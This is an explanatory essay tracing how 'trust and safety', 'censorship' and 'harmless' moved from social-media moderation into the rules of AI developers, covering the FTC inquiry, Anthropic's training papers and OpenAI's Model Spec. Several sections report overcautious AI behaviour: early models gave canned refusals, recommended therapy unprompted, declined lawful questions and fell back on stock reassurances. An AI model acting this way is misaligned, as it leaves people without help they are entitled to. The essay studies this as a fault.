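People usually trace the phrase "trust and safety" to the auction site eBay in 1999. *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, by Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, quotes a press release from that year on eBay's "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which gave users access to customer support and to escrow, where a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. The phrase did not name a team until 2002, when eBay appointed a former federal prosecutor to lead its "Rules, Trust and Safety" team, which looked for fraud before money changed hands. The paper calls eBay a prominent early user of the phrase but does not say eBay invented it. *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, published by the profession's association, TSPA, dates the term's emergence to between 1999 and 2010.

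On an auction site such as eBay, "safety" invites little argument about free speech, because removing a seller who takes the money and ships nothing doesn't suppress anyone's ideas. TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* describes early moderation as dealing with spam and bulk accounts more than hate speech, extremism or disinformation. Those subjects came with social media, along with accusations of bias. The word "safety" had gained acceptance in work against fraud, and companies kept using it after the work expanded to include judgements about politics.

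Companies also described moderation in different terms. Del Harvey headed Trust and Safety at Twitter from 2008 to 2021, while Dave Willner headed Content Policy at Facebook from 2010 to 2013 (On with Kara Swisher, *Social Media's Original Gatekeepers On Moderation's Rise And Fall*). In 2011, Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, defended forums that he himself found morally questionable by saying "We're a free speech site with very few exceptions" (*Reddit quarantined*). Reddit began tightening its rules the following year. Paloma Viejo Otero argued in a talk that Facebook long emphasised the free flow of information, but in November 2019 adopted new core values that gave safety and moderation a larger place (summarised in snurb.info, *How Alt-Tech Platforms Position Themselves on User Safety*, 2024).

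Citron and Waldman (2026) write in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that by the mid-2010s the largest platforms employed hundreds of people and thousands of contractors on trust and safety. Citron had advised many of the companies, and Waldman had studied them from outside. They find that companies have since dismissed many of these people, and that those who remain increasingly document legal compliance instead of trying to make the service healthier. In *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, Jackson (2025) objects that Citron and Waldman bring politics into their account too late. He thinks that public pressure and the threat of regulation secured many of the field's achievements, and that recent harms come from companies not caring about the consequences rather than from a culture of compliance.

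On either account, the work changed a good deal under the same name, which counts against any simple version of the idea that an institution's vocabulary determines what it works on.

### What the platforms called harm

Several researchers have studied platforms' public documents through critical discourse analysis, a close, coded reading of how wording establishes authority and responsibility. DeCook, Cotter and Kanthawala (2021), in *Safe from "Harm"*, searched the blogs, policies and help pages of Twitter, Facebook and YouTube for "harm" and related words and found 270 documents. None of the three companies defined harm clearly or consistently. DeCook and colleagues called the word a "floating signifier", a term whose meaning its user can adjust as needed, and observed that platforms extended its meaning after public outcry, as with misinformation about Covid-19 and the 2020 election.

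The companies also tended to rank and count harm. Facebook measured the "prevalence" of hate speech by how often people saw it, and Twitter sorted coordinated harmful activity into three levels of severity. DeCook and colleagues presume that ranking and counting suit automated detection. The companies' documents described harm mainly as something that happens "offline" or in the "real world", with terrorism and child abuse as the standard examples. The journal version, *Safe from "harm"* (DeCook, Cotter and colleagues, 2022), argues that this narrow idea of harm is itself a form of symbolic violence, because users learn from it whose injuries count. It recommends an approach based on restorative justice.

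Their complaint is nearly the reverse of the charge of censorship. They want companies to recognise more kinds of harm, including psychological ones, whereas critics who speak of censorship think companies recognise too many. Either side could cite the finding that companies stretched the word under pressure. That finding is the best supported, since anyone can compare the documents. The claim that platforms shape what users regard as harmful would need evidence from users, which company documents don't provide.

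According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Safety for Whom?* (2023), a 2022 article by Rosalie Gillett, Zahra Stardust and Jean Burgess found that platforms pick out safety concerns in response to controversies and media panics, then propose solutions that justify more automated surveillance and identity verification. If so, appeals to "safety" can expand a company's powers as well as excuse its restrictions. But this pattern alone does not show bad faith, since it would also occur if a scandal exposed a real danger and the company responded sensibly.

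*Safe Spaces & Free Speech* (2017) notes that people often equate "free speech" rules with little censorship and "safe space" rules with a lot of it, and proposes treating both as design choices about how members should behave. Among Reddit forums for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people, r/lgbt described itself as a safe space and r/ainbow as a free speech zone, and each directed dissatisfied users to the other.

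From June 2016 to July 2017, people posted about 275,000 comments in the two forums. Moderators removed 8.1 per cent of them in the safe space and 1.8 per cent in the free speech zone. Users deleted their own comments at almost the same rate in both, 5.0 against 4.8 per cent. The difference is statistically significant because the sample is so large, but it is weak evidence that the safe space made people censor themselves. Among less frequent commenters, angry words made up 1.30 per cent of the text in the free speech zone and 1.06 per cent in the safe space. Many such differences in language also appeared among people who posted in both forums within the same month, so they are not only due to different people joining each forum. However, the forums had different rules as well as different labels, and the effects of the two cannot be separated in these data.

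### "Censorship-industrial complex"

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he gave several journalists access to internal messages, which they began publishing that December as the Twitter Files. Some of the messages concerned Twitter's decision in 2020 to block links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Others showed the FBI sending the company lists of accounts to review. The journalists saw the messages as evidence that Twitter had suppressed political news and worked closely with the state. Defenders of Twitter's former staff saw employees disagreeing over how to apply a rule on hacked material and turning down some of the requests they received. In 2023 Twitter's own lawyers, by then working for Musk, told a court that the files did not show the government coercing the company.

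Two of the journalists, Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger, testified to a House subcommittee in March 2023 about a "censorship-industrial complex" of government agencies, universities, charities and platforms. Shellenberger counted the Stanford Internet Observatory among its leading members. Four of the five founders of the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* worked there, so he was applying the word "censorship" to people who called their field "trust and safety".

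The phrase groups activities that the law treats differently. An official who threatens a company can violate the First Amendment, but a university researcher who reports a false rumour to Twitter is exercising a right to speak. Shellenberger argues that public funding and regular contact with officials turned the researchers into proxies for the state. This might be true of some projects and not others, and the phrase makes it easy to skip asking which. Lawsuits and congressional subpoenas followed, and the observatory shrank sharply in 2024. Legal costs alone may explain why it shrank, though many of the people behind the lawsuits and subpoenas used the phrase.

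Lawyers call this kind of informal government pressure jawboning. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had urged platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that they had not linked particular restrictions to particular officials. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and had begun restricting some of this material before the contacts at issue. Justice Alito wrote in dissent that officials had coerced Facebook into restricting one of the users, and that the Court should have ruled on the merits.

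The choice of word depends on a question the majority left undecided. If Facebook would have removed a post anyway, the removal was the company's own moderation, but if it acted only because it feared the White House, the removal was censorship even by Moses's narrow definition. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, a unanimous Court had confirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech for the government. That rule is clear enough, but outsiders seldom have the evidence to apply it.

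### How "censorship" became official language in 2025

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". *Pew Survey Shows Growing Skepticism Toward Federal Censorship of Online Speech* (Calvert, 2025) quotes the order's accusation that the Biden administration had suppressed speech under "the guise of combatting 'misinformation'", often through "substantial coercive pressure" on platforms. The order treated this as established, although the Supreme Court had left the question open. Calvert welcomes the order, arguing that no government should decide which statements are false, because officials will abuse the power. Biden officials had defended their contacts with platforms as persuasion during a pandemic, and could point out that the platforms often refused. Both sides use "censorship" to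 mean something a government does.

Two weeks earlier Mark Zuckerberg had said that his own company's moderation systems produced too many mistakes and "too much censorship". He announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, replace it with notes written by users, and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta argued that automated filters had removed a great deal of ordinary political talk. Its critics noted that the change came days before the inauguration of a president who had threatened the company, and Jackson counts the weaker hate-speech rules among the signs that platforms had stopped worrying about consequences. Meta changed its vocabulary and its policy in the same announcement, so nobody can tell from this case whether either led to the other, but the timing is what one would expect if companies choose words to suit whoever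 is in power.

In February the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, extended the charge of censorship to platforms in general. It asked the public for comments on "technology platform censorship", which it called "not just un-American" but "potentially illegal". BCLP's *FTC Chair Requests Information on Big Tech "Censorship"* (2025) quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, inviting submissions from anyone "who has been a victim of tech censorship". His examples were banning, demonetisation (cutting off advertising income) and shadow banning, in which a platform quietly makes a user's posts harder to find. This inquiry into private censorship came within five weeks of the same administration's order about federal censorship.

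Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Takes Aim at Tech Platform Content Moderation* traces the inquiry back to "Preventing Online Censorship", an order that Trump issued in 2020 after Twitter began fact-checking his posts. President Biden revoked the order a year later.

Legally, the request did not depend on the word "censorship". The FTC suggested that platforms might have misled consumers or harmed competition, and it complained of confusing procedures and bans that users could not appeal, which a user could object to without calling them censorship. Commentators disagreed about what to call the inquiry. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC to Investigate Big Tech's Content Moderation Practices for 'Censorship'* (2025) reported an investigation and noted that critics considered it another attempt by the administration to control online speech. Gilman (2025), in *Antitrust at the Agencies*, explains that such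 a request is not a law-enforcement investigation. A regulator that publicly describes lawful moderation as potentially illegal may still influence companies without bringing a case, which is how jawboning works.

*What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?* (Macpherson, 2025) summarises a review of eight years of research that the advocacy group Public Knowledge submitted in response to the FTC. The review found little evidence that platforms moderate conservatives more than their conduct explains. In one study, accounts that supported Trump were more likely to be suspended, but they had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans judged the quality. Another study found that YouTube removed more comments under right-leaning videos, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for features such as calls to violence.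 Where platforms did restrict people disproportionately, those people mostly belonged to marginalised groups.

Platforms have released little data, so these findings are less certain than their number suggests. They also cover only whether platforms enforce their rules evenly, while many conservatives also question whether the rules themselves are fair. A company can apply a rule evenly and still have chosen a rule that one side breaks more often. During the pandemic, most platforms judged posts against the advice of bodies such as the World Health Organization, and consistent enforcement would not matter to someone who distrusted those bodies. User-written notes may not settle the matter. Macpherson cites a study of X, formerly Twitter, in which users marked Republicans' posts as misleading far more often than Democrats'.

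Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci think the underlying problem is legitimacy, because users have so little say in the rules. They quote Senator Ted Cruz asking Twitter's chief executive "who the hell elected you". They also cite a survey of suspended Facebook and Twitter users in which those who thought the process was fair were less likely to break the rules again. Perhaps people who respect rules are more likely to call a process fair. But if the link is causal, users' acceptance depends partly on how companies reach their decisions, which a new name would not change.

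### What passed to language models

Some people moved from platforms to AI companies, including Willner, who later led trust and safety at OpenAI. Categories of harmful content moved too. The priorities that Cryst and colleagues list for their journal include the sexual exploitation of children, intimate pictures shared without consent, suicide, terrorism, hate speech, fraud and false information. Several of these reappear in the rules of OpenAI and Anthropic. The journal's list does not include instructions for making biological weapons. Platform rules mostly concerned what people do to each other with messages, while AI developers also worry about what a single reader could do with an answer.

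Only some of the platforms' moderation tools were useful for text that nobody had written before. Platforms find abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints of uploads with those of known images, a method that cannot work on a new sentence. Classifiers transfer much better because they can judge new material.

The AI and social media fields have borrowed vocabulary from each other. The podcast TecHype uses an AI developer's terms to describe the work of Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, saying he tried to keep the service "helpful, harmless, and aligned with user expectations". Anika Collier Navaroli argued in a 2024 talk, adapted in Columbia Journalism Review as *The Role of Journalism, Law, and Trust & Safety*, that such labels come and go while the work of holding companies to account stays the same.

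Academic criticism of platforms has carried over to AI companies. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) cites the work of DeCook and Gillett and applies the same method to 75 safety documents from three AI companies. It found that the documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments without making clear who is accountable, and presented the companies as stewards of an urgent risk. People who accuse platforms of censorship could make much the same charge against chatbots. Kelley Drye's *FTC Takes Step to End Tyranny of Big Tech with RFI* (2025) notes that the FTC's definition of a technology platform ends with "or other internet services" and so appears to cover almost anything online.

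### A removed post and an unwritten answer

Suppose a woman in Brisbane writes a pamphlet criticising Thailand's king and posts it on Facebook, and Meta removes it. Because the pamphlet already exists, she can appeal, publish it elsewhere, or show a journalist what Meta took down. Now suppose she instead asks Claude to write the pamphlet and Claude declines, as it did when the Oversight Board made such a request. She loses Claude's help, and perhaps some information, but nobody has removed anything she wrote, and she is as free as before to write the pamphlet herself.

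The charge of censorship is therefore harder to apply to chatbots than the FTC's broad definition suggests. Of Ferguson's examples, only banning has a clear counterpart, when a developer closes a user's account. Anyone who calls the refusal itself censorship has to appeal to the user's interest in receiving Claude's answer, or argue that chatbots are now such an ordinary writing tool that refusing to help obstructs the user's own expression. The second argument will get stronger if more people write with chatbots and most chatbots refuse the same things.

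The term "content moderation" does not fit AI models well either. A moderator judges one post at a time, and a platform can put back a post it removed by mistake. Post-training, however, gives a model a general tendency to decline certain requests. If the woman appealed against Claude's refusal and won, Anthropic would have no answer to restore. It could ask the model again with different instructions, but preventing similar refusals for everyone might require retraining, which could change how the model responds to other requests. Refusals are also harder to study. Researchers can compare the posts a platform removed with those it left up, but they have to guess what a model would have written if it had not refused.

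Section 230 distinguishes hosting content from writing it. Its first protection covers information from "another information content provider", and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model writes an answer seems at least partly responsible for it. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated poetry and polemics would fall outside the protection. An AI company could reply that the section also covers makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". That might describe a chatbot summarising a web page, but the argument is weaker when the chatbot writes something new.

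Section 230 removed much of the legal risk platforms faced, both for leaving posts up and for taking them down. Its Good Samaritan provision, which covers taking posts down, matters less to AI developers, because a person whom a chatbot refuses will rarely have grounds to sue. A developer may face most of its legal risk when the model answers.

Many uses of chatbots fall between the two halves of the example. If the woman had written the pamphlet herself and asked Claude only to correct the spelling, a refusal would have been an objection to her own words, but she would still have had the pamphlet. If Claude had written it and she had then posted it on Facebook, Anthropic's rules would have applied to the writing and Meta's rules to the publication, and either company could have stopped it.

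## How AI companies have named their restrictions

A platform can manage with rules about what people may not post, but the developer of an assistant also has to describe a good answer, because the assistant writes the answer. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic called an AI system "aligned" if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these terms because the words are easy to remember and seem to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI. Other developers later borrowed the description.

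### What "harmless" first covered

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (Anthropic, 2021) describes a "harmless" assistant as one that should not be offensive or discriminatory, even through subtext. It should politely refuse to help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb, and ideally recognise such requests in disguise. It should give sensitive or consequential advice with modesty and care. The paper acknowledges that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures, and depends on who is asking, where and when.

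Only the second point calls for a refusal. The others concern manners and caution, so from the start "harmless" covered insults and careless advice as well as help with bombs. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and wrote that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how alignment is defined.

In an appendix, Askell and colleagues define the terms more exactly. Two agents are aligned to the extent that they rank possible outcomes in the same way. A helpful assistant tries to do what is in people's best interests, and a harmless one tries to avoid harming them. The two words mean the same thing if harm is never in anyone's best interest and failing to do what is in someone's interest always harms them. Askell and colleagues kept both words because in practice it is easier to tell active harm from a withheld benefit. But if the words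 mean the same thing, a needless refusal is a kind of harm, a point that companies emphasised several years later.

The appendix also considers conflicts between honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. A frank answer may hurt the person who asked for it, but Askell and colleagues think such conflicts could turn out to be superficial, since all three aims depend on that one person's interests. Conflicts between people are harder to resolve. An assistant that refuses to help with a bomb protects the intended victims and is to that extent not aligned with the bomber. Developers therefore have to ask whom the assistant should be harmless to. For the pamphlet about Thailand's king, the answer could be the king, the people who might hand it out, or the woman in Brisbane who wanted it written.

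Askell and colleagues considered a fourth word, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as intended. They also used "secure" for systems that limit the damage if an AI turns out not to be fully aligned. They thus never meant "harmless" to cover everything people now call AI safety.

Some harmless behaviour appeared without any explicit prohibition. The researchers gave their models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. In none of them did the assistant refuse a dangerous request or resist manipulation, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. They seem to have inferred this behaviour from the assistant's character. The refusal of the Thai pamphlet may have arisen similarly.

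### Harmlessness as a score

To train a model to be harmless, a developer needs a way to score its answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had paid workers score the answers and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The researchers wanted to test the training method and expected a variety of intuitions to be useful.

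The workers came from two online marketplaces for casual labour, and those from the larger one, Mechanical Turk, were based in the United States. Early on, about 20 people had produced roughly 80 per cent of the data. The researchers selected workers by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, without checking whether they agreed about harm. On about 320 examples covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, Anthropic's researchers and the workers later agreed on the better answer only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

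To collect the harmlessness data, workers tried to get harmful replies from the model, such as toxic language or help with planning a bank robbery. At each turn the model offered two replies, the worker picked the *more* harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. For training, the researchers treated the other reply as the better one. The main round produced 42,000 of these comparisons and 44,000 for helpfulness. Later rounds added 74,000 comparisons for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness.

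A second model, called a preference model, then learned to give each reply a score r, so that the scores predicted the workers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a worker prefers A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A scores one point higher and 95 per cent if A scores three points higher. The assistant was then trained further to earn high scores, with a very small penalty for differing too much from the original model. To compare finished assistants, workers chose between replies from two of them, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

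A harmlessness score of this kind predicts which of two replies a small group of Americans would find less harmful. It does not estimate the chance that anyone gets hurt, and because it is relative, it does not show whether either reply was harmful. A related Anthropic project used an absolute scale, from 0 to 4, but workers used it to rate how well they had succeeded in getting the model to say something harmful.

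Other researchers turned the same idea into a yes-or-no question. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) instructs a language model to judge whether a response is "offensive or discriminatory", aids "a dangerous or illegal act", or gives sensitive or consequential advice "without modesty or care". These criteria are nearly the same as the first three notes from 2021, but the "dangerous act" is now "dangerous or illegal", and the note about people and cultures is gone. The model would have to label the pamphlet about the king harmful or not without being told whether Thai or Australian law applied.

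### When evasion became a fault

As a side effect of the April 2022 training, many of the early models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, for instance by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their own data. On a prompt written to provoke harm, "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score, and a model could learn to give that answer just by recognising such prompts. Because the conversations always continued from the more harmful reply, the data contained few thoughtful answers to bad requests.

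The researchers wanted something closer to what they called a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. They partly corrected the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary, helpful tasks, but the improved model still sometimes avoided harmless questions. It replied that it had no opinion on subjective matters when asked who the most beautiful person is. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it said it had no opinion but then described American law and public opinion. But it answered directly that people with mental illness are not crazy.

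The same paper tests a filter that needs no definition of harm. The filter uses the model's internal activity to measure how much a request differs from ordinary helpful requests, and rejects those that differ too much. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best version scored about 0.85 at telling harmful requests from helpful ones without having seen any harmful examples. With ten such examples, the largest model reached 0.94. The researchers describe the filter as rejecting "strange and harmful requests". It doesn't target any idea, so it fits the dictionary's definition of censorship poorly, but it might often reject innocent requests from a user with unusual interests.

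Eight months later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) treated evasiveness as a problem to solve. The paper said that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. The new assistant should still decline unethical requests, but it should always engage with the user and explain its refusals. The paper gave transparency and helpfulness as reasons, and acknowledged in a footnote that evasion could be a virtue in some settings.

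The researchers use written principles at two stages of training. First, a model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its own answer using a principle, and rewrites the answer. The researchers train a model on these rewritten answers. Then a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and the researchers train the preference model on its choices instead of human workers' choices.

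Each stage had 16 principles. One has the model identify how a response is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and another has it choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The researchers admitted that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought that a wider group should redo them. They used the word "constitutional" partly to stress that a developer cannot avoid choosing some principles, even if they remain hidden, which the word "harmless" makes less clear.

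Bai and colleagues also changed how they measured harmlessness. In April, workers judged which reply was more harmful. In December, the workers who rated the finished models were told to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness ratings between models trained only to be helpful and models trained to be both helpful and harmless became much smaller. The researchers thought that the new instructions had lowered the ratings of the evasive models and raised those of the others. However, they had also switched to workers from a different company and made some changes to the models, which may also have affected the gap.

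"Harmlessness" may have come to measure something slightly different under the same name. Canned refusals, which had scored well in April, scored worse in December. But the older preference data still rewarded evasion, so one group of models probably grew more evasive as training continued and scored lower as a result. The new constitutional models were almost never evasive, although with too much training they began using the stock phrase "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

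### OpenAI and "intellectual freedom"

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), a copy of that draft, describes it as guidance for researchers and the people who label training data, and states that the company had not yet used it in that form. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the draft's default behaviours, which include "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate" and "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping", but also "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

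The February 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec grew from about 10 pages to 63, according to techyes' *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*. It also introduced the term "intellectual freedom". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to this principle and explains it as the idea that AI should let people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". The announcement adds that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", as long as the model isn't causing significant harm.

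This language emphasizes the user's freedom, whereas "harmless" describes the assistant's character. It also shifts the burden of justification, because if no idea is off limits, a refusal has to be justified by significant harm. But the new text is less of a reversal than the slogan suggests, since the 2024 draft already told models to be objective and not to try to change people's minds. The phrase "arbitrary restrictions" also does little to resolve the debate, because hardly anyone would call a restriction they defend arbitrary. OpenAI still wanted its models to refuse to give detailed bomb-making instructions or help violate someone's privacy, and called these limits "guardrails".

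In the same announcement, OpenAI named three aims for its models: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain "OpenAI's license to operate". The third aim is an unusually frank admission that a restriction may protect the company. It also makes restrictions harder to label, because a refusal that avoids a scandal or a hostile law might protect the company without preventing serious harm.

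By October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had gained a set of "red-line principles". It introduces them with the sentence "Human safety and human rights are paramount to OpenAI's mission", which combines the language of protection with the language that critics of censorship use. In March 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its safety rules could limit intellectual freedom, and wrote that it imposes such rules only when it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models. It also wrote that the meaning of "helpful and safe" depends on context and value judgements, and argued that a more intelligent model could not settle that meaning by itself.

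In an example from the March 2026 post, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the Spec if it first asks the user to justify the business ethically. The "hostage negotiator" of 2022 was supposed to challenge users in a rather similar way, but selling tobacco is legal, and Anthropic's researchers had in mind people trying to provoke serious harm. The disagreement may therefore be more about which requests are harmful than about how to handle harmful ones.

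OpenAI defends this restraint by citing its own power. If it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A critic could answer that OpenAI already does this when it writes its hard rules, though on fewer subjects. OpenAI is still changing the wording. Its release notes record another update to the Spec in August 2026 and mention separate principles for teenagers.

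### Safe answers and excessive caution

In August 2025 OpenAI researchers proposed "safe completions", a training method that the company used for GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending largely on what the user seemed to intend. This works badly for dual-use subjects such as biology and computer security, where the same information can help a student or an attacker. The new method bases rewards on the model's answer rather than the user's apparent intent, and favors the most helpful answer that the safety policy allows. Someone who asks how a dangerous virus spreads might get a general explanation without laboratory instructions. In OpenAI's own tests, the method made models safer and more helpful.

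In OpenAI's term "safe completion", "safe" describes the answer rather than the request, and "completion" sounds like the opposite of a refusal. The restriction remains, but a fluent general answer can hide it. OpenAI could reply that partial help is better than none for most people, and that a model can state what it is leaving out. Whether users know about the omission depends on how the model words its answer.

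Anthropic moved in a similar direction. The constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 treats over-caution as a fault, which includes refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, adding needless warnings, and moralising when nobody has asked. In December 2022, Anthropic's researchers had still called evasive answers "completely harmless" and objected to them on other grounds. The 2026 text denies that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe, which comes close to the 2021 appendix, where withholding a benefit could itself be a harm.

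The same constitution uses "broadly safe" in a special sense, to describe a model that does not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems. This meaning is much closer to the abandoned term "handleable" than to refusing to discuss bombs, which the constitution treats mainly under avoiding harm. So when Anthropic calls Claude safe, it may mean that Claude accepts correction, while a user whose request has just been refused is likely to think of forbidden subjects.

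### Refusals as political bias

When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it treated refusals as evidence of bias, though it might once have presented them as caution. It wrote that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics because of the text available on the internet. It reported that Llama 4 refused under 2 per cent of prompts on such topics, compared with 7 per cent for Llama 3.3, and that its refusals were more evenly balanced between viewpoints.

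OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests for political bias in late 2025, a few months after the US government began to demand "unbiased" AI from its suppliers. OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some neutral and some politically loaded. It looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and declining to engage without a good reason. By this measure, its GPT-5 models were about 30 per cent less biased than earlier ones.

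Anthropic preferred the word "even-handedness". It gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and compared how well they handled each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides evenly in 94 per cent of pairs. Anthropic counted refusals separately, which matters because a model that declined both essays would treat the two sides alike while helping neither.

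A complaint about "bias" can concern a single answer, which may be wrong on its own, but judging "even-handedness" requires seeing how the model treats the other side. Companies can use either word without addressing the question of authority that "censorship" raises. For example, a company can promise to treat left and right alike without saying why it should decide which subjects are out of bounds for both.

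### The same reply under different yardsticks

Suppose a user asks a lawful but controversial political question and the model replies only "I can't answer that". A reader would judge this reply quite differently depending on which of the successive documents they applied.

| Yardstick | Likely judgement of the reply |
|---|---|
| Workers' comparisons, April 2022 | Less harmful than most alternatives, so it scores well |
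| Raters' instructions, December 2022 | Worse than an equally harmless reply that engages with the question |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, February 2025 | A breach of intellectual freedom, unless an answer would cause significant harm |
| Safe completions, August 2025 | A loss of help, if a safe answer was available |
| OpenAI's test of political bias, October 2025 | A sign of bias, if the model had no good reason to decline |
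| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Over-caution, if the harm was unlikely |

The table shows a clear change in how companies evaluate refusals, but not how often their models refused. techyes reported that the February 2025 Model Spec would not immediately change how OpenAI's products behaved. OpenAI explained in its March 2026 post that it usually writes the Spec for a point up to three months ahead. Training may lag behind the text, contradict it, miss unusual situations, or produce the right answers for reasons that don't hold in other situations.

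OpenAI has tried to measure how closely its models follow its Model Spec. When it announced the February 2025 version, it reported that its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system of May 2024 had. It attributed most of the gain to better training, though some might have come from changes to the policies. Later tests described on OpenAI's alignment blog found further improvement, with the more recent GPT-5 models' compliance rates in the mid to high 80s per cent. OpenAI cautions that some increase was expected because the Spec had changed after the older models were trained.

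Suppose an old model refuses 10 out of 100 sensitive questions, exactly as the rules of its day required, and so scores 100 per cent. New rules then count six of those refusals as mistakes, and the same model scores 94 per cent. A new model that refuses only the other four scores 100 per cent. The company can truthfully report a six-point improvement, and users do get six more answers, but both models followed the rules they were trained on equally well.

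A compliance score depends on both what the model does and what the company currently wants. Separating the two would require putting the same questions to old and new models and counting refusals under a fixed definition. Meta's figures for Llama come closest because they include a refusal rate for both models, although Meta chose the questions itself. Even a measured fall in refusals would not show that the new vocabulary caused it. OpenAI, for example, might have found that users disliked refusals, changed the training, and then looked for a suitable phrase.

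### What three companies mean by "safety"

Besides rules for their models, AI companies publish blog posts, help pages and policy papers about safety, which reach a wider public. De and colleagues studied 75 such documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They chose these companies by chatbot market share. They left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed business customers, and Perplexity because they regarded it as a search engine.

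The researchers searched each company's website through Google, in a private browser window, for any of seven words: harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation and responsibility. They collected the top 25 results and excluded duplicates, broken pages, marketing and anything by outside authors. The final collection, which ended in July 2025, contained 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research documents.

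For the critical discourse analysis, one researcher read a random selection of documents and drafted codes such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", which a second researcher helped refine. Both then coded five more documents from each company, revised the codes, and repeated the process. The first researcher then coded the whole collection, for content and then for language, and the team compared the results to work out the assumptions behind them.

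Three of the six findings concern what companies discuss as safety. The companies spread responsibility without settling who is accountable for actual harm. They describe their internal committees and support some regulation if it is limited. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google warned that the wrong liability rules might stifle innovation "or even reduce safety". The companies also list many risks, from biased answers to biological weapons, and respond with continual testing and monitoring.

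The other three findings concern how the companies talk. First, they establish authority by citing their expertise and listing distinguished advisers. OpenAI, for example, argued that it had to be at the forefront of AI capabilities to deal with AI's effects on society. Second, they present safety as global and never finished because nobody in a laboratory can foresee every way a model will be used. Third, they use comparisons. Anthropic likened its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft, while Google illustrated a badly chosen goal with a robot barista that throws the coffee to deliver it faster.

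De and colleagues acknowledge that they saw only public documents from three companies, that their readings are interpretive and do not generalise, and that corporate language changes quickly. They also relied on a search engine's ranking to select each company's pages, and nearly all the Google quotations come from two documents. One of these, the source of the barista example, appears to be a white paper on AI governance from 2019, several years before Google had a public chatbot. They stopped collecting documents just before OpenAI introduced safe completions.

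The search was also broad, so a page could enter the collection because it mentioned trust or transparency, even if it never used the word "safety". The researchers justify this by defining safety to cover inclusion, equitable access, transparency and accountability. Under a narrower definition, such as protection from injury, omitting who pays for damage would leave a gap in a safety page but would not mean the page had failed to address safety. The findings also mostly concern how companies want governments and the public to see them, and explain less about why a chatbot declined a particular request.

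### A claim to authority or a description of the work

De and colleagues read this language as a way for companies to consolidate power. If AI is as dangerous as a nuclear plant and only its builders understand it, they seem the natural people to set the rules. They can then cite safety to justify both developing a powerful model and restricting what the public may do with it. On this reading, a company that appeals to safety is asking users to accept a refusal because of who made the decision, before anyone has shown that the answer would have hurt somebody.

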